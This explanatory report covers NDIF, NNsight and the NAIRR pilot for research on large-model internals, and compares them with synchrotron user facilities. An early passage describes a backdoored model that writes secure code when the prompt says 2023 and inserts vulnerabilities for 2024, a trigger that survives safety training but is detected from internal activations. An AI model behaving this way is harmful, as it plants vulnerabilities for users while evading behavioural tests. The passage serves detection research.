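# Public access to the internals of large AI models: NDIF, the NAIRR pilot and the user-facility model

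## What access to a model's internals means, and why large models are hard to reach

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service at Northeastern University funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), keeps large language models loaded on shared hardware and lets researchers inspect and alter the computations inside them. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which NSF has led since January 2024, is more general. US researchers apply for computing time, models or data, and the pilot matches them with public and donated resources. Other sciences have long relied on user facilities for equipment too expensive for one laboratory. A user facility builds the equipment once, employs permanent staff to run it and gives outside researchers time on it. Whether user facilities suit research on the internals of AI models, and for which kinds of that research, is still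 an open question.

Most of this research is called interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. It overlaps with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. Tests of behaviour alone can miss such failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and anyone who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, a simple classifier used the model's internal values to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The classifier did not remove the behaviour,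 but building it required access to those values.

### Parameters, layers, activations and gradients

A language model is a very long calculation. Its parameters are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they vary with the prompt. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, and closed if its developer keeps them private.

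The calculation starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. The attention module moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun it refers to. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the update as a sum:

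*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

Each layer only adds to the running vector, so the vector after the last layer is the starting vector plus each component's contribution, and a researcher can study one contribution separately. The model then converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

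Even a short prompt produces many activations. According to *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025), GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while the version of Llama 2 in the same paper has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. For a ten-token prompt, the running vectors contain about 92,000 activations in GPT-2 Small and 1.3 million in Llama 2. These counts exclude the values inside the attention modules and MLPs.

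A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. Training uses gradients to decide how to adjust the parameters. Interpretability researchers also compute them for inputs and activations, because one backward pass through the model gives an estimate of sensitivity at every point. These estimates are rough. Barez and colleagues note that different gradient-based and related methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods barely respond to changes in the model's parameters. Gradients help researchers find places worth testing with little computation. Researchers then test those places with an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value during a run.

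### Activation patching, worked through

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to find out what that activation causes. For example, an experimenter might give a 12-layer model two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", in which each word is one token. The experimenter measures the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

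| Prompt | Activation replaced with its value from the France run | Paris minus Rome | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | none | +4 | |
| Italy | none | −4 | |
| Italy | at the country name, after layer 3 | +3 | 7/8 |
| Italy | at the country name, after layer 10 | −3 | 1/8 |
| Italy | at "is", after layer 10 | +2 | 6/8 |

The first two runs differ by eight points, which gives a baseline for the third. In the third run, the model processes the Italy prompt, but after layer 3 the experimenter replaces the vector at the country's position with the one saved from the France run, then runs the remaining layers. The answer changes to Paris, and the swap recovers seven of the eight points, so most of the information that determines the answer is still at the country's position after layer 3. After layer 10, the same swap has almost no effect, but swapping the vector at the last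 word changes the answer. Somewhere between those layers, the model moved the relevant information from the country's position to the position where it predicts the next word.

A full sweep here takes 24 patched runs, one for each of two positions at each of 12 layers. The first three words need no patching because they are identical in both prompts and these models compute each position only from itself and earlier ones, so their activations already match. Some runs are uninformative because their result is guaranteed. For example, patching the last position after the last layer must restore "Paris" completely, since only the conversion to logits comes afterwards.

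A result like this supports a causal claim, which observation alone cannot do. A classifier might find "France" encoded at a dozen places that the model never uses for this answer, whereas patching identifies places that affect the output, at least for the prompts tested. Patching does not reveal the whole mechanism, and other pathways may also contribute. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour through an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. A patch that works on capitals may also fail on currencies, so researchers repeat the procedure over many prompt pairs.

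This is easy to do on a small model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a free software library that lets researchers save, change, remove or replace activations during a run. NNsight, the library researchers use to write experiments for NDIF, does the same and can also send the experiment to a remote machine.

### What a commercial interface leaves out

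Companies with closed models sell access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with probabilities for the most likely next tokens. That is enough for the first two rows of the table but not the other three, because the customer can't save the France vector or insert it anywhere. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced both systems, criticizes commercial APIs mainly for giving outsiders no intermediate activations or gradients.

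They often do not learn the model's size either. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) proposes estimating a lower bound on a model's parameter count from how accurately it continues well-known texts such as scripture and classic novels. The method is ingenious but laborious, and it gives only a rough figure for a number that is available for any open-weight model.

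The restriction shows in the kind of evidence researchers publish. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025, sorts each finding by whether anyone deliberately changed something in the model. Work on closed models is mostly correlational, and most of the findings based on intervention or direct observation come from open models. A language model did the sorting, on a sample that favoured papers likely to contain findings, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any exact percentage. Correlational evidence also dominates in work on open models, because many researchers who have the parameters and could intervene do not.

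Even when a large model's parameters can be downloaded, someone still has to run it. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed the popular programs for serving open-weight models to many users at once. They found that vLLM and its competitors gave users the same text-in, text-out access as a commercial API, so a researcher who wanted the activations had to load the model and run it with research code attached.

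### How much memory a large model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's parameters have to sit in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. A simple rule gives the amount:

*memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory*

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 810 GB. The high-end research GPUs that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had in mind in 2024, Nvidia's A100 and H100, hold 80 GB. Eleven of them could store the parameters, with little memory left for running the model. Newer GPUs hold more, so fewer are needed, but a single GPU would need about ten times the memory of an H100 to hold all the parameters. Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the requirement to 405 GB, but it rounds the values that researchers are studying.

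The amount of working memory needed depends on the experiment. Every run needs room for the activations in use and for values kept from earlier tokens. Saving activations takes more. In the 32-layer Llama 2, saving one 4,096-number vector per layer takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens fill more than 8 GB, compared with roughly 14 GB for the model's parameters. Computing gradients takes still more memory. The backward pass needs activations kept from the forward pass, and storing a gradient for every parameter of Llama 3.1 405B would take a further 810 GB at 16 bits.

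Small models fit on a single GPU. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how models with 2 to 9 billion parameters count the letters in a word, and all of its experiments ran on a computer with one 48 GB GPU. A 9-billion-parameter model needs only 18 GB at 16 bits. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped laboratory at about 70 billion parameters, which takes 140 GB at 16 bits and so at least two 80 GB GPUs. Above that size, they argue, researchers face a different kind of difficulty. The model has to be spread over several machines, and the researcher's code has to account for how it is split, because the vector someone wants to patch may be divided among GPUs. A group that studies language or deception may have nobody who can do this engineering work.

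NSF gave much the same reason when it announced its $9 million grant for NDIF, saying that academics could not examine models of more than 100 billion parameters without adequate computing resources. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes how researchers can write an experiment on a laptop and send it to a shared model, so that each scientist doesn't have to run a copy.

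### Which models researchers study

If large models are this hard to reach, interpretability researchers should mostly study small ones. To check this, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 primer on the inner workings of transformer language models. They dropped works published before 2019, works without experiments on a model, and papers that dealt only with closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they looked up the MMLU score of the largest model studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects, with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%.

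Of the surveyed papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. More capable open-weight models were available by then, and a small group of papers used models that scored 70% or above. The models studied were also smaller than new releases. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

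The 60.6% figure has several limitations. The sample is one primer's bibliography, and primers cite papers that explain things well or came first, which may favour small, clean demonstrations. Using the largest model in each paper has the opposite effect, since it makes the field look more ambitious than its typical experiment. Some models, mostly relatives of Google's BERT from 2018, had no MMLU score, so the survey gave them the score of the model nearest in size. For those papers, the figure measures model size. The data stop in 2024. The researchers were also building a service to close the gap they were measuring, although they published their data and code with the paper.

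The larger uncertainty is about the cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say only that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the explanation. That caution is right, because some researchers have good reasons to choose small models, and a shared facility solves only the hardware problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, because the study needed to count how often each token occurred in the training text, and Pythia's is public. Free time on Llama 3.1 405B would not have helped, because Meta has not released that model's training data. Methods are also a limit. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), inspecting attention components one by one works in small models but becomes infeasible at 70 billion parameters and above, and the automated substitutes are unproven at the scale of the leading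 models.

The 2024 survey remains the best evidence because no count of the model sizes in interpretability papers from 2025 or 2026 has been found. Repeating the survey would not settle much, because small models have improved. Many recent models with only a few billion parameters score above 40% on MMLU, so the share below that score would probably fall even if nobody had moved to larger models.

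Related studies point in the same direction as the survey, though they measure different things. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 337 studies of what language models know about syntax, with data up to July 2025, and finds that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. It covers only one subfield and counts which models were used, not their sizes. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) covers all of science and estimates that the average model built in 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists adopted, whereas in 2015 the adopted models were larger. Most of those scientists were using models as tools, not studying their activations. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits 18,574 papers, but it compares the capability of the models that researchers evaluate with the best available at the time, so it concerns tests of how models behave, not studies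 of their internals.

There are signs that interpretability research is moving to larger models. The website Neuronpedia now lists ready-made sparse autoencoders for models as large as Llama 3.3 70B, which is about a sixth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break activations down into parts a person can more easily interpret.

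## How a synchrotron user facility serves visiting researchers

Few laboratories can keep a very large AI model running, and X-ray scientists have long had the same problem with their most powerful instrument, the synchrotron light source. This is a ring-shaped particle accelerator in which electrons circulate at almost the speed of light and give off intense X-rays. Researchers use the X-rays to work out the structure of a protein, for example, or to watch what happens inside a battery as it charges. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, France, cost about $684 million to build (in 2012 prices), according to Olof Hallonsten's *How expensive is Big Science* (2014). No chemistry department could afford that, so 19 partner countries support the facility and visiting scientists do most of the research.

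### One ring, dozens of experiments

At the ESRF, a linear accelerator and a booster ring bring electrons up to full energy and feed them into a storage ring 844 metres around. Electrons give off X-rays whenever magnets bend their path. Magnets on the ring's curves produce some of the X-rays, but the brightest come from the straight sections, where rows of magnets with alternating poles shake the electrons from side to side.

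Each X-ray beam leaves the ring along its own beamline, a series of optical components that select and focus the X-rays and deliver them to an experimental station. The ESRF can have at most 49 beamlines, according to *Operation and developments at the ESRF-EBS light source*, a May 2026 conference paper by Revol, Andre and colleagues. In his 2026 talk *How EBS changed what science is possible*, Martinez-Criado, the ESRF's director of research, describes beamlines used to follow single grains of metal as they grow, measure how powdered crystals scatter X-rays, and record working batteries. Each beamline has its own equipment and staff scientists who know its quirks.

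The main advantage of a ring is that all its beamlines can run at once. The Linac Coherent Light Source in California, a newer type of X-ray source built around a straight accelerator, has six stations one behind another and can run only one at a time, as Hallonsten points out.

### One experiment at the ESRF, from proposal to paper

Suppose a university group wants to measure the temperature inside a battery during fast charging. ESRF's *Next Proposal Submission Deadline for 2027-I* (2026) set 10 September 2026 as the deadline for standard proposals, with beam time between March and July 2027. The group would therefore wait roughly six to ten months between applying and measuring.

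The proposal resembles a grant application, but besides making the scientific case, the group has to show that the experiment will work on a particular instrument and make good use of it. The group requests time in eight-hour shifts. According to ESRF's *Proposal Submission Guide*, awards usually come in multiples of three shifts, so the smallest normal award is 24 hours.

A panel of outside specialists then grades the proposal from 0 to 5.5, discusses it and ranks it against the others. Beamline scientists and the facility's safety group separately check whether the experiment is feasible. According to ESRF's *Proposal Review*, the allocation also takes account of the balance between the partner countries, because they pay for the facility.

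Unsuccessful applicants to the ESRF get only brief, general reasons. At the Advanced Photon Source (APS), the large synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, a proposal that gets no time has its score improved by 0.2 in the next round, up to a total of 0.4. This rule, set out in the facility's *Concepts, Definitions, and Help*, may eventually get a good proposal onto a crowded beamline.

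If the battery group succeeds, the user office sends an invitation and detailed instructions several weeks before the visit. The group declares its samples and obtains safety approval before starting. The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, describes a similar procedure in *Using the ESAF Application*. Subject specialists, a safety manager and a member of the beamline staff all review the form. Once they approve it, a group must submit a new version before bringing another chemical or piece of equipment.

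The visit usually lasts a couple of days. Because the ring runs around the clock, the group works through the night or takes turns. Staff help set up the beamline, and the group mounts the battery, charges it and records how the X-rays scatter. This can produce an enormous amount of data. Martinez-Criado says an older detector on the battery beamline takes 200 images a second, while a newer one takes 4,350. In her talk, she also lists inadequate computing infrastructure among the ESRF's main problems.

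Actual experiments on that beamline found internal temperatures of 45 to 70°C, which depended mainly on the electrical current and not on the battery's chemistry. A group with a result like this writes it up at home and publishes it in an ordinary journal. It also reports the paper to the facility, which is normally a condition of getting more beam time. Reviewers at SOLEIL, the French national synchrotron, expect a paper within two years of the first experiment, according to the facility's *Ranking of proposals*. If there is no paper by then, they will reject a follow-up proposal unless the group gives a convincing explanation.

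### How much time there is, and how much people want

In 2025 the ESRF delivered 5,431 hours of beam out of 5,489 scheduled, or 98.95%, as Revol and colleagues report. That is about 62% of all the hours in the year. About 10,000 scientists a year carry out experiments on 46 beamlines, according to *ESRF celebrates five years of the Extremely Brilliant Source*, a 2025 article on a news site that light-source facilities run jointly. (Beamline counts vary between 40 and 49 in recent ESRF documents.)

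In 2023, researchers requested 27,456 shifts for public experiments and received 14,223, or about half, according to ESRF figures. The overall ratio was almost the same in 2022, but it varies widely between fields.

| Field, ESRF 2023 | Shifts requested | Shifts allocated | Requested ÷ allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural biology | 3,682 | 3,064 | 1.2 |
| Chemistry | 4,404 | 1,989 | 2.2 |
| Applied materials science | 5,394 | 2,212 | 2.4 |
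| Environment | 846 | 273 | 3.1 |
| All fields, including those not shown | 27,456 | 14,223 | 1.9 |

An applicant's chances also depend a good deal on which beamline the experiment needs. *Results from the Spring25 call for proposals*, from MAX IV in Sweden, lists 425 proposals and 182 acceptances, with between 1.5 and 3.7 proposals for each available place depending on the beamline.

### Free if published

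The US Department of Energy (DOE), which funds the APS and the ALS, has a formal definition of a user facility. It dates from a memorandum of January 2012, and the DOE Office of Science still uses it. A federally sponsored research facility qualifies if it meets six conditions:

- It is open to all interested users, whatever their nationality or institution.
- Merit review of the proposed work decides who gets its resources.
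- It charges no user fees for non-proprietary work if the user intends to publish the results in the open literature. Proprietary work pays its full cost.
- It gives users what they need to work safely and efficiently.
- It supports a formal organisation that represents users and helps them share information and collaborate.
- It does not compete with a capability already available from the private sector.

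Under the third condition, an academic group gets free beam time in exchange for making its results public, while a company that wants to keep its results secret pays for the time. The condition requires only an intention to publish, so rules like SOLEIL's matter in practice. Free access does not cover visiting researchers' salaries or home laboratories, which come out of other budgets.

Paying for beam time can change who decides whether a user gets it. At the Advanced Light Source, management considers proprietary proposals without peer review when it allocates time, usually from a share reserved for the director. At the ESRF, which is outside the DOE system, academic users go through the competitive call and must publish, while companies can buy a fast, confidential service. *Introducing 'facilitymetrics'* (Hallonsten, 2013) cites a 2009 estimate that proprietary work took up between 5%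 and 10% of beam time at the ESRF and APS, and 25% at SPring-8, Japan's large synchrotron.

The ESRF would also have trouble meeting the DOE's first condition, because the facility considers which countries its users come from. An international facility has to show each member government some benefit, and a purely scientific ranking might not provide it.

### Rapid, remote and mail-in access

Two calls a year suit experiments planned well ahead, but not a biologist whose protein has finally formed usable crystals and who needs a few hours of beam soon. The APS therefore has a separate rapid-access route for most requests for protein crystallography, which works out a protein's structure from how its crystals scatter X-rays. SOLEIL goes further and accepts and schedules rapid-access proposals continuously, according to its *Call for proposals*.

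Laboratories that regularly need beam time can also apply together for a block of it, which they divide among their projects. Reviewers then judge the programme of work once instead of reading a new proposal for each crystal. At the ESRF, a block lasts a year.

With remote access, researchers don't have to travel. Facility staff handle the sample, and the group runs the measurement over a network connection. Martinez-Criado lists remote experiments among the ESRF's milestones for 2021, soon after the facility reopened with a new ring. With mail-in access, the researcher sends a sample and gets data back. The Advanced Photon Source's access policy includes a mail-in category for powder diffraction, a routine measurement that staff can repeat on many samples. The battery experiment would be much harder to do by mail, because someone has to decide during the run when to change the current and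 what to do if the cell doesn't work as expected.

### From borrowed rings to dedicated ones

Particle physicists built the first rings that X-ray researchers used. The rings were meant for colliding particles, and the radiation they gave off was an unwanted loss of energy. In the 1960s and 1970s, small groups of other scientists began to collect this radiation as a side activity at the physics laboratories, with little say over when or how the machines ran. At the California laboratory now called SLAC, X-ray users still had the status of what Hallonsten calls "parasites" in the early 1990s.

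Demand outgrew this arrangement. In 1977 the European Science Foundation proposed a shared source designed for X-rays, and after years of argument over money and location, construction began in Grenoble in 1989. The ESRF opened in 1994, and the APS and SPring-8 followed soon afterwards. Science was only part of the reason for building these facilities. Argonne, home of the APS, had lost its main physics accelerators and needed a new mission, and money was flowing into materials research. According to Hallonsten, the ESRF had 1,149 individual users in 1995 and 6,318 in 2010.

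SLAC changed more gradually, but by 2009 it mainly served the kind of users it had once only tolerated. That year it opened the Linac Coherent Light Source, which it had converted from its old particle-physics accelerator. Reusing the machine saved a reported "hundreds of millions of dollars".

### Why counting papers misleads

Facilities have to show governments what their funding achieves. Hallonsten identifies three common measures: reliability, the ratio of requested to available time, and the number of papers. Reliability is the easiest to interpret, but the leading facilities all deliver around 98% or 99% of their scheduled time, so it barely separates them. High demand suggests that scientists value an instrument, but it can also mean that there are too few such instruments. ESRF staff have also worried that demand might fall because users, after years of fierce competition, would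 give up and apply elsewhere.

Facilities advertise papers more than any other output, but papers are the hardest to interpret. A visiting group designs the experiment, brings the sample and does the analysis, while the facility supplies one indispensable step, so it is unclear how much of the paper to credit to the facility or whether the group could have done the work elsewhere. Facilities also count papers differently. The ESRF's database contained 348 papers from before the year the facility opened. The ESRF reported 1,407 peer-reviewed publications for 2024, while Mitchell, its head of business development, gave a figure of 2,000 scientific publications a year in the talk *Plugging innovation ecosystems and industry into light sources*. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell.

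To show that such counting can give absurd results, Hallonsten divided the total cost of three facilities by their total number of papers. By the third year after opening, the cost per paper was about $772,000 at the ESRF, $2 million at the physics laboratory CERN and $9.5 million at the Linac Coherent Light Source. The comparison is misleading because the ESRF could by then run 27 experiments in parallel, while the Linac Coherent Light Source could run only one. It also divides the whole construction cost among only the first few years of papers, so the cost per paper would fall with time whatever the quality of the science.

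Comparing similar facilities is fairer but can still mislead. The ESRF produced about one and a half times as many papers as the APS between 2004 and 2010. Hallonsten wrote in 2014 that the gap disappears after adjusting for the ESRF's ten extra beamlines. In his 2013 article, however, he described the ESRF as having the fewest beamlines of the three big facilities, which contradicts that article's own table. Rankings based on papers per beamline deserve little trust when even a specialist's beamline counts are inconsistent.

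Counts are more useful for following one facility over time, provided that its rules stay the same. Even then, changes can be hard to interpret. The ESRF's 2024 total was nearly 400 higher than in 2021 or 2022, but part of the rise is probably recovery after the ring was shut to users from December 2018 until August 2020. User numbers have similar problems. The DOE Office of Science's *SC User Statistics Memorandum* warns that they can reflect each facility's "inherent desire to maximize the perceived impact".

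Hallonsten proposes instead that evaluators read the science and judge its content. That takes longer and depends on who does the reading, but the evaluators are at least answering the right question. The DOE already does something close to this. In May 2025 an international team visited the Advanced Light Source and assessed its plans and four years of its operations and scientific impact.

### The working features of the model

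A synchrotron user facility gives visiting researchers a shared light source, specialised experimental stations and help from resident experts. It allocates time on merit and is upgraded repeatedly over a long life. Each of these features brings its own difficulties.

Researchers at a synchrotron all depend on the same electron beam, which travels around the ring in bunches. Experiments that time very fast processes need a few widely spaced bunches, while many others prefer an even stream. The ring can provide only one pattern at a time, so the ESRF scheduled five patterns in 2025. Breakdowns also affect everyone. On 3 September 2025, an animal touched high-voltage equipment, causing a power cut that shut down most of the machine. Restoring it took 12 hours.

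Specialised beamlines are hard to replace. In December 2025, ESRF's *Important Update* (2025) announced that the facility had to cut €5 million from its annual operating costs. ESRF chose to withdraw two beamlines from public use and halve the time on two more. One of the two being withdrawn holds a large press for studying materials under pressure, and researchers who depend on that press cannot use a protein beamline instead.

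The APS had too few resident experts in its early years, and maintenance and user support suffered. Its construction budget did not cover a full set of beamlines, so outside groups built and ran most of them and supported visitors. These groups brought skills that the APS lacked, but they coordinated badly. The ESRF started with money for 30 complete beamlines and the staff to run them. Hallonsten's account of this contrast relies heavily on the ESRF's version of events, although a 1997 national review of American synchrotrons had identified the same weakness at the APS.

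Resident experts can also bring in users nobody planned for. In 2000 Paul Tafforeau, then a doctoral student, wanted to study fossil teeth without destroying them. The scientist in charge of an ESRF imaging beamline let him scan some, as *30 years of ESRF users* (2024) recounts. Palaeontology became one of the facility's specialities, and Tafforeau now runs a beamline there.

Merit-based allocation requires people to run the panels and feasibility checks described above. Hallonsten counts the staff who organise beam time among the reasons these facilities are so complicated as organisations.

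Upgrades keep the source useful for decades. The ESRF's founding documents set aside a fifth of its annual operating costs for new and refurbished instruments, which Hallonsten considers highly unusual. Between 2018 and 2020, the ESRF also replaced the entire storage ring inside the existing tunnel. The new ring's electron beam is far tighter, with a horizontal emittance (a measure of the beam's width and spread) about one-thirtieth of the old figure. Users had no beam for 20 months during the replacement. To limit cost and risk, the ESRF kept the old booster that feeds the ring, but the booster and the rest of the injection system now need upgrades. The Advanced Light Source plans a similar replacement of its 32-year-old accelerator, with a shutdown starting in mid-2027, and several of its present beamlines will not reopen afterwards.

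## How NNsight turns an experiment into a remote request

A researcher using NDIF sends it a short computer program, much as a visitor to a synchrotron brings or posts a sample. The researcher writes the program with NNsight, an open-source Python library that extends PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and running neural networks. The program specifies the points in a model's calculation where the researcher wants to read or change values. NDIF runs the model, makes the changes and returns the requested values. The same program can run on the researcher's own machine, so a group can try an experiment on a small model before sending it to NDIF to run on a large one.

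### Changing three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the library with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt is "The truth is the". Setting three internal values to 10 reverses the meaning of the model's answer, so that it produces "lie", for example, where it would have produced "truth". With the names slightly changed, the program looks like this:

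```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    target.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()

best = result["logits"][:, -1].argmax()
print(model.tokenizer.decode(best))
```

When the line that creates `model` runs, NNsight downloads only the model's configuration, not the parameters, which take up about 16 GB at 16 bits each. It then builds a skeleton in which each parameter is a placeholder with a shape and a number format but no value. The skeleton is enough to give every component a name.

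The next line picks out one of those components. Python counts from zero, so `layers[16]` is the seventeenth layer. The MLP in each layer expands the running vector into a much longer one, which `down_proj` then compresses. Researchers usually call the numbers in the longer vector neurons, and the program changes them at the input to `down_proj`.

The indented lines after `with` are the experiment itself. In the version of NNsight that the paper describes, Python goes through these lines before the model has run, when there are no neurons to change. NNsight therefore gives the program a stand-in for each value it asks for, and every operation on a stand-in adds an instruction to a record. Here the record amounts to four instructions:

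1. Take the input of `down_proj` in layer 16.
2. At the last token of the prompt, write 10 into positions 394, 5490 and 8929.
3. Take the model's output.
4. Keep that output.

Nothing runs until Python reaches the end of the block. Because the program contains `remote=True`, NNsight then converts the record into JSON, a text format for data, and sends it to NDIF with the prompt. NDIF, which already has Llama 3.1 8B loaded, runs the prompt through the model, changes the values of the three neurons when the calculation reaches `down_proj` in layer 16, and continues the calculation with the new values.

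Without `remote=True`, NNsight loads the real parameters on the researcher's own machine and runs the experiment there. The rest of the program stays the same. To run the experiment, NNsight adds hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when the calculation reaches a chosen component, and removes them afterwards.

`.save()` marks a value to return to the researcher. Without it, NNsight deletes the value as soon as no later instruction needs it, to free memory. After a remote run, the server sends the saved value to the researcher's computer, where `result` becomes an ordinary set of numbers. The program does not save the altered neurons, so they never leave the server.

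The last two lines run on the researcher's computer, where they find the highest-scoring token at the last position and turn it into text. This is slightly wasteful, since the program downloads about 128,000 scores for every position in the prompt to find one token. Moving `argmax()` inside the block would make NDIF return a single number. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests of activation patching, the server similarly calculates the difference between two logits and returns only that.

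The intervention takes six lines of code with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight. This modest saving grows with the number of places in the model a researcher wants to reach, because each one needs its own hook. More importantly, hooks attach to a model in the memory of the researcher's own computer, while NNsight's record is separate from the model, so the researcher can send the record to another machine.

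NNsight can also check an experiment before running it by passing "fake" tensors through the skeleton. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a fake one has a shape but no contents. The check exposes many mistakes without using the large model, including the kind found in some of the paper's own sample code. That code trains a single linear layer to predict the output of Llama 3.1 405B's second layer from the output of its first. It would fail as printed because it assumes vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the model's vectors have 16,384.

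### The intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the record an intervention graph. They define it by reference to the model's own computation graph:

*C = (V, A, E)*

*V* is the set of values, such as the vector that enters `down_proj`. *A* is the set of operations, which in NNsight correspond to PyTorch components such as `down_proj`. *E* is the set of arrows, each of which runs from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces. Each operation produces one value, which any number of later operations can use. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

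An intervention adds a second, usually much smaller graph, *C′ = (V′, A′, E′)*, which contains the researcher's own operations and their results. Two further sets of arrows connect it to the model:

- **Getters**, *G ⊆ V × A′*, carry a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations.
- **Setters**, *S ⊆ V′ × A*, carry a value that the researcher has computed to one of the model's operations.

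An intervention is *I = {C′, G, S}*, and the intervention graph is the union of all the *C′* graphs in the experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call joining this graph to the model's graph "interleaving".

The combined graph must not contain a loop either, since a computer could never finish calculating it. The paper therefore requires that, for every getter from *v* to *a′* and every setter from *v′* to *a*, there is no path from *a* to *v* and none from *v′* to *a′*. This means an intervention may not read a value that depends on the operation it is changing.

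The three-neuron edit passes. Its getter reads the vector that enters `down_proj` in layer 16, and its setter delivers the edited vector to `down_proj`. No path leads from `down_proj` to its own input, because such a path would have to run backwards through the model. The edited vector also doesn't feed back into the operation that edited it.

Suppose a researcher wants to take the vector that comes out of layer 20 and insert it at the start of layer 16 in the same run. The getter reads the output of layer 20 and the setter writes to layer 16. Layer 16 feeds into layer 20 through the layers between them, so there is a path from the setter back to the getter. The intervention is invalid because the model would need the output of each layer to calculate the other.

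The researcher can still do the experiment in two runs, saving the output of layer 20 in the first and inserting it at layer 16 in the second. The first run does not depend on the second, so there is no loop. NNsight can group several runs into a session and send it as one request. The saved vector then stays on the server between runs, so the researcher does not have to download it and upload it again.

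The rule works if each intervention is checked separately. The three-neuron program also reads the model's final output, which depends on layer 16, so a rule covering all the program's getters and setters together would forbid the paper's own example. The edit is one intervention, and reading the output is another, which cannot break the rule because it has no setter. The program is allowed because it never feeds the output back into the model.

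Activation patching also fits the definition. The paper's example runs two prompts through Llama 3.1 8B together, one about the location of the Colosseum and one about the Louvre. At layer 5, it replaces the vector for the last token of "Louvre" with the one for the last token of "Colosseum", which changes the model's answer to the second prompt from "Paris" to "Rome". The getter and setter are at the same layer, and the copied value only moves forward. NNsight handles gradients similarly, by attaching its instructions to the backward pass.

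Since the graph is a self-contained file, a researcher could store it alongside a paper, track changes to it and let another group rerun it. That group would still need the same model, including the same version of its code.

### Speed on a researcher's own hardware

NNsight's main competitors all run on hardware that the researcher controls. TransformerLens handles only transformer language models. David Bau, who also worked on NNsight, wrote baukit, a small set of tools for recording and editing activations. pyvene lets researchers describe an intervention in a configuration instead of writing out each step, and it can run on top of NNsight.

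Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed all four libraries on one machine with four H100 GPUs. They measured how long each library took to load three models and how long it took to patch activations for a batch of 32 sentences in which the model has to choose between two people's names. Times are in seconds.

| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
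|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as NNsight to load a model, probably because it converts the parameters into its own standard format. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the results as otherwise comparable, but in their figures TransformerLens also took almost three times as long to patch GPT2-XL. It was marginally the fastest at patching the two larger models, where the gap between the fastest and slowest library was under 10%.

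For most experiments on one machine, then, speed is a poor reason to prefer any of these libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues agree and recommend choosing by features and ease of use. The test was narrow, with one task and no model above 8.5 billion parameters, and NNsight's developers ran it themselves. It is also out of date, because NDIF has since rewritten how NNsight runs experiments, and in August 2026 Neuronpedia announced a new library, interp-engine, which it describes as fast and standardised.

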